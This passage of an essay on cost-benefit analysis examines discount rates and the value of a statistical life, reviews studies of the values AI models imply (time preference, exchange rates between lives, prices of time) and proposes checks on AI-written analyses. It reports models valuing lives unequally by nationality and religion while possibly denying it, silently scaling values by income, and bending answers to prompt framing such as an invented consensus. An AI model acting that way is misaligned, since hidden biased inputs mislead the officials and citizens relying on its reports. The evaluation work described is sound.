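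The table changes one assumption at a time. The results for δ and for a VSL of $3 million come from putting those values into the same equation, and the other results are Jones's.

| Assumption changed | Best spending each year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (VSL $10 million, δ 1%, ten years) | 15.8% |
| VSL $15 million | 20.2% |
| VSL $5 million | 8.3% |
| VSL $3 million | 2.7% |
| δ of 0.1%, as Stern chose | about 17% |
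| δ of 3%, Nordhaus's starting point | about 14% |
| Catastrophe after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Catastrophe after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The dispute between Stern and Nordhaus hardly matters here. Changing δ from 3% to 0.1% raises optimal spending by about a fifth, whereas the same change in Nordhaus's DICE model multiplied the carbon price by nine. The effect is small because discounting has little time to act over a 10-year wait. A longer wait lowers the share of GDP spent each year, mainly because the spending is spread over more years. Total spending still rises, from about one and a half years' GDP for a 10-year wait to about two for a 20-year wait.

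The VSL matters far more, since all of the benefits in the main version are lives saved. Using $3 million instead of $10 million cuts optimal spending by more than four fifths, and below about $2.4 million optimal spending is zero. Counting future people nearly doubles optimal spending if, as Jones assumes, the future generation is as large as the present population and each of its lives is worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old today.

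The value of a statistical life (VSL) may not fit this use. Researchers estimate it from risks of around 1 in 100,000, and Jones applies it to a risk a thousand times larger. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. The model limits how much people can give up each year, but it still values their lives at the rate estimated from tiny risks.

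The effectiveness of the spending is also uncertain, and this is a question of fact. If a full year's GDP removed 20% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best level of spending would be 7.2% of GDP. If the spending were one-fifth as effective as in the main case, the best level would be zero. There is almost no record of such spending to estimate its effectiveness from, so this question may be as hard to settle as any of the values.

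### Delay, lives and margin

These cases are too few and too controversial to show how often values decide a result across government, but they suggest when values are likely to do so. An analyst can check whether that is likely in a given analysis before arguing about any value.

The delay between cost and benefit comes first. The table compares the present value of the same benefit at 2% and at 7%.

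| Years until the benefit arrives | How many times more it is worth at 2% than at 7% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 120 |

A policy paid for today, whose benefits all arrive in ten years, passes at both 2% and 7% if its benefits, discounted at 2%, are more than 1.6 times its costs. If the benefits take a century to arrive, they must be more than 120 times the costs, and few policies do that well. The discount rate therefore has a large effect on the social cost of carbon but little effect on Jones's answer.

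How much the value of a statistical life (VSL) affects the result depends on the share of a policy's benefits that comes from preventing deaths. The $3 million left after the largest correction for publication bias is 78% lower than the Department of Transportation's $13.7 million. If prevented deaths make up a fifth of the benefits at the higher value, using the lower one reduces total benefits by only 16%. If they make up all of the benefits, the policy passes at both values only if its benefits at the higher value are at least 4.6 times its costs.

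Some policies have benefits well above their costs even at a low value of a statistical life (VSL). The EPA expected its 2024 limit on fine particles to cost about $600 million in 2032 and to prevent 4,500 deaths that year. Prevented deaths made up nearly all the benefits, and at $3 million each, those 4,500 are worth $13.5 billion. People whose VSLs differ by a factor of four can still agree about the limit if they accept the forecast of prevented deaths.

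Almost anything, including an ordinary mistake, can reverse the result for a policy close to break-even. In 2024, EPA estimated a margin of $62 billion for its vehicle standards before counting health and climate effects. It later estimated that repealing the standards would save $1.1 trillion on vehicles, and a 6% error in an estimate of that size would erase the margin. In such a case, checking battery prices may be more useful than debating δ.

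This kind of check can miss a value judgement that is presented as a fact. EPA's limit of two and a half years of fuel savings looks like a finding about car buyers, but it works like a discount rate of 40%. A list of the analysis's discount rates would show only 3% and 7%, so a reader would have to ask what happened to the fuel savings in the other years to notice the higher rate.

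## Which values AI models bring, and whether they could supply them

EPA officials chose to count only two and a half years of fuel savings, and critics could ask them why. An AI model that writes an analysis has to fill in every value its user leaves out, and possibly no one chose those values. Sometimes it repeats a figure from its training data, such as an official discount rate. At other times its recommendations imply a value it never states. Researchers have mostly studied these implied values. They offer a model many pairs of options, such as money now or more money later, and work out which trade-off best explains its choices.

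### Money now or money later

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, offered models a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the later sum that a model was as likely to choose as the $1,000. If that sum is $2,000 after a year, a dollar a year away is worth 50 cents now.

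They then compared the results with two formulas. Exponential discounting, the usual method in cost-benefit analysis, takes off the same percentage every year. Hyperbolic discounting makes a dollar after a delay of D worth 1/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience, so the percentage taken off each year shrinks as the delay grows. Someone who discounts this way may prefer a larger, later sum to a smaller, earlier one while both are far off, then switch as the smaller one gets close.

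The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fitted the hyperbolic curve closely and the exponential one poorly, and larger models generally came closer to the hyperbolic curve. The shape of the curve cannot show how much weight a model gives the future, because a hyperbolic curve with a large discount parameter k gives next year very little weight. It therefore doesn't support the conclusion of Mazeika and colleagues that the models "place considerable weight on future value". Their main analysis also excluded models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

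*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) estimated k itself with a 27-question test that psychologists use on people. The models' k was below 0.005 per day. It was 3 to 8 times lower than the human figure of about 0.013, or roughly 0.0016 to 0.0043. The table compares these values with two discount rates from the climate and regulatory debates.

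| Source | Impatience | Worth today of $100 in a year | Worth today of $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on the questionnaire | k = 0.013 a day | $17 | $2,100 |
| Models, most impatient | k = 0.0043 a day | $39 | $6,300 |
| Models, most patient | k = 0.0016 a day | $63 | $17,000 |
| US guidance, higher rate | 7% a year | $93 | $1,150 |
| Stern | 1.4% a year | $99 | $249,000 |

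Over one year, even the most patient model discounts far more steeply than any government. Over a century, both the models and the people seem to discount less than the 7% rate would, but the last column means little because it extrapolates to a hundred years from answers about delays of a few months. The questionnaire measures how someone handles their own money in the near future, so it provides almost no evidence of which rate a model would use for a flood wall.

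Earlier results point in the other direction. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated yearly discount rates for an early GPT model of about 170% to 195% when the prompts were in languages that can leave the future tense unmarked, and about 195% to 221% in languages that usually mark it. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 discounted more steeply than people. Whether models are more or less patient than people seems to depend on the model and the test.

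A model's answers to one kind of question may not carry over to another. Rios-Sialer and colleagues had models choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline for receiving the money. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, but Qwen3-4B, the small open model they studied most closely, still chose the larger sum about half the time. Its answer depended on the position of the options and almost not at all on the size of the reward. Of the 30 models they tested, only leading commercial ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose sensibly at least 95% of the time. Asking for reasoning first made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter one more patient.

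### Exchange rates between lives

*Utility Engineering* also contains the best-known claim about how models value lives. The researchers showed a model two outcomes, asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, and required it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they put the options in both orders. They then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen so that this formula predicts the model's choices as well as possible:

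P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a utility gap into a probability. If the gap is zero, the model picks each option half the time. For each group of people, the researchers fitted a second curve to the utility of saving N of them:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

One way to compare how a model values lives in two groups is to find how many lives in each give it equal utility. On this measure, GPT-4o valued about ten American lives the same as one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives the same as one atheist life. It also valued Chinese lives above American ones and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny these preferences when asked directly.

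These rankings match neither side of the dispute over the VSL. A uniform VSL would make every exchange rate one, while a VSL that rises with income would value American lives above Pakistani ones. Weighting by need would favour Pakistan over the United States, but would not favour Japan by a factor of ten.

The exact numbers are not very reliable, because the second curve turns small differences in utility into large exchange rates. If a is 0.5 for both groups, a utility gap of 1.15, on a scale from about −3 to 3, produces a tenfold exchange rate, and widening the gap by only 0.35 doubles that rate. Mazeika and colleagues checked their method with seven languages, typing errors, different question wordings, different labels for the options and long stretches of unrelated software text. The utilities from these versions correlated strongly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but a few utilities could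 still shift by 0.35 without much weakening a correlation across many outcomes.

The logarithm also conflicts with how cost-benefit analysis counts lives, because it values going from 100 lives saved to 1,000 the same as going from one to 10. An analyst using a VSL would count 900 extra lives in the first case and nine in the second.

Critics can also point out that forced choice gives a model no way to call the options equal or refuse to choose. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever order the options came in, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues reasonably interpret this as indifference, and their utilities predicted choices better once they averaged over both orders. The averaging also means that a habit of answering "A" can't by itself produce a tenfold exchange rate. The effect of the question's wording is harder to correct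 for, because a model asked to judge an "implied state of the world" may respond to what a rescue suggests about the circumstances as well as to who gets rescued.

It is also unclear how far these utilities guide a model's other behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose their highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between models' fitted utilities and their behaviour. Its estimates for Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, also suggest that the number of people saved can matter more than their nationality. The highest-ranked country outcomes each involve saving 60 people, in Bangladesh, Yemen and Sudan, and the lowest each involve saving one.

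### The price of an hour

Cost-benefit analyses of roads and railways depend heavily on the value of the time saved, and researchers have measured in money how models value time. Cedro and colleagues told six models to act as a personal assistant and decide whether the user should accept a payment for waiting longer, walking further, going hungry or receiving a painful electric shock. They varied the payment from €0.10 to €1,000 and recorded the amount at which a model accepted half the time. The table gives prices in euros.

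| Model | 60-minute wait | Same, with the user writing in the first person | Same, with reasoning before the answer | Shock at 50% of pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 1.19 | below 0.10 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 4.41 | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 2.49 | 3.23 | 148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 2.93 | 0.55 | above 1,000 |
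| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 6.74 | 10.50 | 4.77 |

Among the models, the highest price for an hour's wait was 55 times the lowest. Rewriting the request in the first person, without changing the wait, reduced the ratio to about seven. Llama's price rose from €0.96 in English to more than €1,000 in Chinese. Some answers made no sense. Several models turned down money for waiting zero minutes, and some rejected offers of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 more often than nearby amounts.

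These models are now old, but newer ones also disagree. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models a similar question for users in 193 countries, with offers from $1 to $25 for a 60-minute delay. The researchers used three wordings of the prompt and changed only the user's country.

| Model | Average price in Africa | Average price in Europe | Variation between countries that average income explains |
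|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $8.80 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 | 26% |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 | 24% |

All five models gave Europeans the highest price, and four gave Africans the lowest. GLM's African figure is almost at the $1 floor, so the true gap may be wider than the table shows. Mistral's last column excludes one wording, under which it gave every country the maximum of $25.

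A bus lane that costs $10 million a year and saves Europeans a million hours of waiting would pass a cost-benefit test at Claude Haiku's or Mistral's price for an hour, but fail at the other three models' prices. GLM and DeepSeek appear to scale the value of time by income, the practice that caused the 1995 dispute over pricing deaths in poor countries. Economists have arguments for it, since hourly wages are lower in poorer countries. But nobody in this experiment asked for the adjustment, and a reader who saw only one country's figure couldn't tell that the model had made it. The study by He and colleagues takes no position on which treatment is fair.

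A study of driving looks more encouraging. Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, asked GPT-4o to rank 13 routes from an earlier survey of people. The routes differed in cost, travel time and whether there were trucks on the road. GPT-4o's answers implied a value of $7.92 per hour saved, within the survey's inflation-adjusted range of $6.02 to $10.56. The model also valued time more for business trips than for leisure, as people do.

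However, GPT-4o's value of time responded less to income than people's does. Telling the model that the driver earned $50 an hour instead of $15 raised the value only from $6.74 to $8.77. The value also rose when Yan and colleagues raised the prices of the faster routes. Their regression implies about $8 an hour for a young female graduate earning $25 an hour on a business trip at the original prices, and about $43 at the highest ones. People also respond to the prices they are offered, but the researchers had human answers only for the original prices, so the close match was shown only at those prices. The survey's range is below the value that the US Department of Transportation recommends.

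### The case for models as instruments

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, the economists Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for taking a model's trade-offs seriously, by comparing them with people's. They asked people to choose between whole lives, which avoided the main problems of wage studies.

The researchers started from 28 short life stories, each describing a person's work, family, friendships and death. They randomly varied the age at death between 60 and 90, the household income by up to a third either way, and details such as hardship at work. About 3,000 Americans read pairs of stories and picked the life they would prefer for themselves. The sample contained 29,748 choices after weighting to match the US adult population. GPT-5.4 received the same pairs. It couldn't have copied the survey's results from its training data, because nobody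 had published them.

Two people who read the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person about 66% of the time when it answered directly and about 68% when it reasoned first. The model's answer therefore predicted a stranger's choice better than another person's answer did.

GPT-5.4's answers are steadier than people's, but they don't reflect more insight into people's preferences than people have themselves. When the same person was shown the same pair of stories four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. People also have different preferences, and Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, without the noise in their answers, an average of 20% would prefer the less popular story. They estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs, but even a model that always identified it would agree with a random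 person only about 69% of the time.

For cost-benefit analysis, the rate at which a model trades income against years of life matters more than how often it correctly guesses a person's choice. Dividing the weight on each feature of a life by the weight on income gives that feature's value in money. The table shows how far GPT-5.4's answers differed from people's.

| | Worth of a longer life, compared with people's answers | Cost of hardship at work, compared with people's answers |
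|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 45% higher | 31% lower |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 127% higher | 75% higher |

The direct answers are close enough that the difference could be chance, but with reasoning the gap on longevity is too large for that. Reasoning therefore made the model better at predicting choices but worse at pricing them. Errors of the same size would turn a VSL of $10 million into $14.5 million or $22.7 million, a bigger jump than the difference between EPA's figure and the Department of Transportation's. Without the human survey, nobody could have known which way of asking would come closer.

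This is impressive as a supplement to surveys. A researcher could try out hundreds of questions on a model for almost nothing, then pay people to answer the best ones. Abdel Haq and colleagues also suggest using models where surveys are impossible, such as for past generations or people without internet access. The method would be most useful in those cases, but nobody could check its results. Their findings give some reason for doubt, since telling GPT-5.4 a respondent's age, sex, family situation and attitudes did not make it noticeably better at matching preferences. They tested only OpenAI's models, and two of the smaller ones did worse.

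### What agreement with the average settles

A model that matches average preferences gives useful evidence about the VSL, because agencies that use one want it to reflect what people would give up for safety. The match doesn't settle whether a regulator should use the average for everyone or adjust it for age or income. It also provides little evidence about children, since every life in the study lasted at least 60 years. And respondents chose a life for themselves, rather than deciding how much a government should spend to lengthen other people's lives.

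A model's agreement with the public does much less to justify its value for δ, the pure rate of time preference. If impatience is a mistake, as Pigou thought, a model that reproduced it perfectly would reproduce the mistake. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet tell whether models recover preferences or copy systematic biases. Neither surveys nor the text that models learn from can include the preferences of people not yet born.

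A model could help estimate δ for someone who thinks governments should serve the preferences people actually have, but evidence that the model is accurate can't show that governments should serve those preferences.

Developers can also change the values a model brings. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73% to 91%. The AI generated the citizens, six for each question, using profiles drawn from US census data. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed Qwen3-4B's time preference without retraining it, by adding a set of numbers to its internal activity as it ran. The strongest setting that worked well multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. A company could use such methods to give a model the public's preferences or its own, and the user of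 a finished analysis would have no easy way to tell which.

### What happens in a full analysis

None of these experiments asked for a cost-benefit analysis. A brief search found no published study that asked models to write a full one and recorded which discount rate or VSL they picked. A model that shows steep discounting on a questionnaire may still write "3% and 7%" in a report, because thousands of reports in its training data do. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) comes fairly close, although it studied budgets, which contain no explicit discount rate. It had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide up social budgets for Spain and Germany, and compared the results with actual spending patterns from the OECD. It also found two styles of justification, one built around sums of money and the other around programmes.

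*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, describes an informal test of how models handle empirical estimates. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were asked to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours that new rules would take.

| Rule, hours per company in the first year | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
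|---|---|---|---|
| California, privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90 to 250 | 400 to 580 |
| California, automated decisions | up to 360 | 80 to 300 | 450 to 730 |
| US Commerce Department, reports on advanced AI | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

The article concludes that officials systematically underestimate compliance costs. That may well be true, since government auditors have found large errors in such estimates. But the chatbots' figures can't confirm it, because no one compared them with the hours that companies actually worked. ChatGPT's first-year estimates were mostly near or below the official ones, and the three chatbots' estimates for the last rule differed by a factor of four. Asking a model to speak as a compliance officer may also raise its estimates.

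The article discounts ten years of costs at "the federal two percent discount rate", although it appeared seven weeks after President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 guidance on regulation. Using 7% would have cut the value of a steady ten-year cost by about 22%, a much smaller change than the differences between the chatbots.

The best evidence on steering also concerns facts. Yanjie He's *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested four models on 40 policies whose effects economists had already measured, such as a fine for collecting children late from daycare, which increased lateness. The harder questions asked whether a policy had increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference. When asked plainly, the models were right 72% of the time. When the prompt mentioned an invented "analyst consensus" that the policy had no effect, accuracy fell to 34%, about what guessing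 would achieve.

Telling the models that they were experienced econometricians also lowered accuracy, to 53%, largely because they then answered "no significant change" too often. Asking them first to list causes and confounding factors raised it to 94%. Accuracy across all the prompts ranged from 52% for GPT-4.1 to 94% for GPT-5.2. Repeating a question ten times and taking the most common answer barely helped, because models tended to repeat the same mistakes. Forty cases is a small set, but the fall from 72% to 34% is too large to dismiss.

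Yanjie He could measure the damage because each question had a right answer. But if a user's remark moved a model's discount rate from 3% to 5%, no accuracy score would fall, and both rates would seem defensible in the report.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could test this directly with the invented water-pipe programme. They would give each model the programme's cost and the number of deaths it prevents each year, leave out the discount rate and the VSL, and ask for a full analysis with a recommendation. The programme suits the test because the result depends on the missing inputs.

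| What the researchers vary | Versions | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model | five, from different companies | whether the verdict depends on the product |
| Setting | EPA rule, Department of Transportation rule, UK Treasury appraisal, no country named | whether the model finds the right official default |
| User's aim | none stated, hopes it passes, hopes it fails | whether the aim moves an input |
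| Wording | three paraphrases | how much of the variation is noise |

Running each of these 180 combinations 20 times would take 3,600 analyses, fewer than half of the 8,000 trials in Yanjie He's study. For each run, the researchers would record the discount rate, the VSL, the source the model gives for each, and the verdict. Adding a second programme that passes at every plausible value would show whether a model adjusts its inputs only when the result is close. In separate conversations, they could also ask each model which discount rate it recommends and give it the money questionnaire, then check whether the rate it recommends, the rate it uses and the rate its choices imply agree.

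Since δ has no correct value, the scoring would have to assess how the model chose its inputs. A model that follows current guidance should report results at both official rates for an American rule, and apply the Treasury's lower rate to lives saved in a British appraisal. If a user writes "use 7%", the model should use that rate and say so. But if a user mentions only that their company would have to pay for the pipes, the model has no reason to change the discount rate. If its average rate rises when that sentence is added, the model has moved a value judgement towards the user's interests.

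The researchers would need to use dated versions of each model, as Abdel Haq and colleagues did, because a provider can change a model without telling anyone. They would also have to repeat the experiment with each new release.

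## What can still be checked in an AI-written analysis

An experiment like that would show how a model tends to behave. A minister or judge usually has only one finished report, and its recommendation may depend on a discount rate that no evidence can confirm. Readers can still check most of the report, including whether the sums are right, whether the sources exist, and whether the conclusion follows from the stated values.

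### Mistakes under anyone's values

Ordinary mistakes can matter as much as a disputed value. The hypothetical water-pipe programme costs $2 billion now and prevents 20 deaths a year from year 21 to year 50. The table shows four mistakes a report on the programme could contain. The VSL is $10 million in every row except the last.

| Mistake | Result in the report | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the 20-year delay, at a 7% discount rate | gain of $0.48 billion | loss of $1.36 billion |
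| Uses 20 deaths a year from a study that found 15, at 3% | gain of $0.17 billion | loss of $0.37 billion |
| Presents the withdrawn 2% rate as current US guidance | gain of $1.01 billion | gain of $0.17 billion at 3%, loss of $1.36 billion at 7% |
| Compares EPA's VSL of $7.4 million, in 2006 dollars, with costs in 2024 dollars, at 3% | loss of $0.39 billion | gain of $0.50 billion |

Stern and Nordhaus could have agreed on every correction. To catch the first mistake, a reader needs only a calculator and the figures for each year. If a benefit of B in year t appears in the report with a present value of PV, the discount rate behind it is:

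r = (B / PV)^(1/t) − 1

The $200 million benefit in year 21 should appear as $107.5 million at 3%. If it appears as $48.3 million, the calculation used 7%, whatever rate the text gives. A report that prints only totals doesn't allow this check, so a reader should ask for the yearly figures or the code. Working out one year by hand is a better test than only rerunning the code, because a program that leaves out the delay still runs without an error message.

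To check the official discount rate, a reader has to go to the office that sets it, because even recent documents can cite old guidance. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) discusses a Supreme Court ruling from June 2026 but cites the withdrawn 2023 edition of Circular A-4. The paper cites it only to show that analysts must assume a discount rate, so the withdrawal doesn't affect its argument, but anyone who took the current rate from that edition would get the wrong one.

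### Tracing a number to its source

AI models seem fairly good at finding empirical inputs, at least in health economics, where researchers compare treatments by the cost of each unit of health gained, such as a quality-adjusted year of life. In a 2026 conference abstract, *Benchmarking Generative AI Tools for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis (CEA) Model Input Curation*, Ganna, Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to find five inputs for an existing model of treatment for major depression, including probabilities, costs and measures of quality of life. Two reviewers independently scored the answers on eight criteria, including accuracy, transparency and the validity of citations.

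ChatGPT and Claude each scored 10 out of 12, and Gemini scored 9. All three finished within ten minutes, and their inputs led to similar cost-effectiveness results. They lost points mainly for reporting uncertainty incompletely and sometimes giving citations that were hard to trace, not for using wrong values.

This is encouraging, but the test covered only five inputs for one well-studied illness. The scores also combine accuracy with other qualities, so 10 out of 12 does not mean 83% of the numbers were right. If a town wants to know how many of its pipes contain a carcinogen, there will be no published answer for a model to retrieve.

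According to *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026), analysts often take the inputs of cost-effectiveness models from the literature or from experts, and each source has its own uncertainty. At a 3% discount rate, the pipe programme fails the cost-benefit test if it prevents fewer than 18.4 deaths a year. If a report gives an estimate of 20 without a range, the reader can't tell how likely the true number is to be below 18.4.

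The same paper points to another check. Modellers' first estimates rarely reproduce observed figures such as deaths by age group, so they adjust the estimates until the results match. A reader can do a rough version of this for the pipes. If they have been in use for decades, the carcinogen should already be killing people. A forecast of 20 prevented deaths a year can't be right if the local cancer registry records only 12 deaths a year from that cancer.

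Invented citations are easier to spot. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025) tested models on life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to waste. Reviewers found invented content in most models' answers. They found no invented citations from the Claude, Mistral, Nova and OpenAI models, but the sample was so small that the true rate could still be nearly 10%. If a model invents one citation in ten, a reader who checks ten citations will find them all genuine about 35% of the time. The reader would need to find 29 genuine citations in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below 10%.

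Newer models still generate unreliable references, according to *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026). The researchers withheld the models' full outputs because releasing them could identify published papers that contain fabricated references, which means some invented sources had already got past editors.

A real source that doesn't support the number attributed to it is harder to catch than an invented source, because the link works and the title looks right. An AI-written analysis should quote the sentence or table entry behind each important input, so that the reader can check the input against it without searching a 60-page study.

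### The same values throughout

Readers can object to an analysis that uses two different values of a statistical life (VSLs) even if they have no opinion on what the VSL should be. Suppose a city considers banning diesel lorries from its centre. The ban would prevent 10 deaths a year from air pollution but cause two more road deaths, because drivers would take longer routes. If an analysis values the first group at $3 million each and the second at $13.7 million, the ban gains $30 million and loses $27.4 million, so the benefit looks only slightly larger than the loss. Both figures have supporters, but using any single VSL for both groups makes the benefit five times the loss.

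Readers can also check whether values are consistent across reports, for example when a minister approves a dam using a 3% discount rate and rejects pipes using 7%. Sometimes a difference has a good explanation, such as the UK Treasury's lower rate for health. This check can't detect a value that an agency applies consistently but that most people would reject.

Finally, the reader can compare the conclusion with the figures. The pipe programme passes only narrowly at 3%, so a summary that calls it "clearly worthwhile" overstates the result. Caputo suggests that AI systems give members of Congress a sentence stating which VSL, discount rate and baseline the conclusion depends on, followed by the result under other assumptions. A parameter register already contains the information for that sentence. Caputo warns that a system that settles such trade-offs by itself risks "values laundering",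 in which a moral choice appears to be a neutral calculation.

### Changing what should not matter

Some faults only appear when someone runs the analysis again. In a swap test, the tester changes a detail that should make no difference and checks whether the inputs change. For example, the tester might say that a Republican governor proposed the pipe programme in one run and a Democratic governor in the next, or move the pipes from a rich suburb to a poor district with the same population and risk. The discount rate, the VSL and the list of effects should stay the same.

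Running each version of the prompt once proves little, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model uses a 3% discount rate in all three runs for one governor and in one of three for the other. A gap that large would arise by chance 40% of the time. With 20 runs for each governor, a gap of 18 runs to 11 would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

A reader still has to interpret any difference between the two versions. If the VSL falls when the pipes are in a poor district, the model may be adjusting for income, and the user can decide whether they wanted that. Moving the programme from Ohio to Manchester should change the discount rate, because the official default is different. Swap tests also miss any bias that affects both versions equally, such as always ignoring non-fatal cancers.

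Rewording the request tests whether the result depends on its wording, as it did in Yanjie He's experiments on steering. This test misses mistakes the model makes under every wording, and some rewordings change the task itself.

A court case from May 2026 shows what such tests might have caught. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, describes it in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026). In 2025 two staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. It flagged many other grants only because their descriptions mentioned a race or gender.

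Removing race from a description and asking again would probably have exposed the pattern. Asking whether DEI was a grant's main purpose, instead of whether it related "at all", would probably have produced fewer flags. Nobody seems to have tried either check, so both claims are guesses.

### Two opposed briefs

*AI in Government* (2025), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, argues that AI cannot be an objective analyst when the officials using it openly want to deregulate. When a sponsor wants a particular answer, it may be better to commission two analyses, one making the best case for the policy and the other the best case against it.

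Readers can then look only at the inputs on which the two reports differ. Suppose both estimate that the pipe programme prevents 20 deaths a year but use different values for three other inputs. The report in favour shows a gain of $2.23 billion, and the report against shows a loss of $1.66 billion.

| Parameter | Report in favour | Report against | Report in favour, using its opponent's figure | Report against, using its opponent's figure |
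|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 2% | 7% | loss of $1.02 billion | gain of $0.71 billion |
| VSL | $13.7 million | $10 million | gain of $1.11 billion | loss of $1.42 billion |
| Cost | $1.9 billion | $2.3 billion | gain of $1.83 billion | loss of $1.26 billion |

Of the disputed inputs, only the discount rate changes whether the programme passes. At 2% it passes with either side's VSL and cost estimates, and at 7% it fails with either. The reader can therefore focus on the discount rate and set aside the arguments about engineering costs and the VSL.

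Agreement between two reports that argue opposite sides is stronger evidence than agreement between two neutral ones, because each side had a reason to attack the other's figures. It is still weak evidence if the same model wrote both, since both may leave out the same option, such as treating only the worst pipes. Using models from different companies helps a little, although their training data overlap. Advocates may also pick extreme values to make the reports' results differ more, so each side should have to cite a source for every input.

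### The agency must give its own reasons

In the United States, errors found by checking an analysis can have legal consequences, because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 tells courts to set aside regulations that are arbitrary or capricious. Ascher's *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026), a response to the plan to draft transport rules with Gemini, explains that a rule can fail because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. The agency must also respond to public comments and provide a "full analytical defense" of any model that informed the rule. Courts have long insisted that the agency, not the computer, is responsible for a policy decision.

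Ascher thinks an agency cannot meet these duties by approving or proofreading a model's output. He calls the arguments for this view reasonable but untested. He sees a particular danger in models' tendency to reinforce the premises of the prompt. That matters in rulemaking, where officials often know which result they want.

In August 2026, former federal officials similarly warned Bloomberg reporter Lee that courts might overturn actions agencies took with the help of AI, because the law requires reasoned decisions. Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, added that people generally can't tell how current AI systems reach their conclusions.

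The objection that AI models are opaque is weaker for a cost-benefit analysis than for other uses, because people can check a one-line spreadsheet formula without understanding the model's inner workings. The difficulty is justifying the inputs. If a model chose a 3% discount rate, the agency still needs a reason for that rate other than the model's choice. An explanation that the model writes afterwards helps only if officials examine it and accept it as their own.

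The grants case suggests that courts will hold agencies to this. The government argued that ChatGPT had only provided "context" for its decision to cancel more than 1,400 grants. The court answered that ChatGPT's classifications were the government's own, because DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the results. But this was a constitutional case about free speech and equal protection, so it doesn't settle what counts as a reasoned explanation for a regulation. The duty to explain also matters less when an agency doesn't rely on its cost-benefit analysis, and EPA said it didn't rely on the one for its vehicle repeal.

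Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, describes another obstacle for challengers in an abstract that appeared in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). To argue that an agency misused AI in a rule, they have to know that it used AI, and agencies don't disclose this for particular rules. AI-written text can also go unnoticed. Courts make the problem worse by presuming that officials have done their work properly. Dooling accepts that AI can help with rulemaking but calls policy decisions "human terrain".

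In *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, McQue reports the lawyer Kay Firth-Butterfield's complaint that the public has no way to question how and why lawmakers used AI tools.

Most of the checks in this section can be done without knowing who wrote the analysis. Mixing 2006 and 2024 dollars, for example, is a mistake whether a model or an economist makes it. Secrecy about AI use matters more for Ascher's argument that an agency merely approved a machine's decision, and for swap tests, which require access to the model and the prompt.

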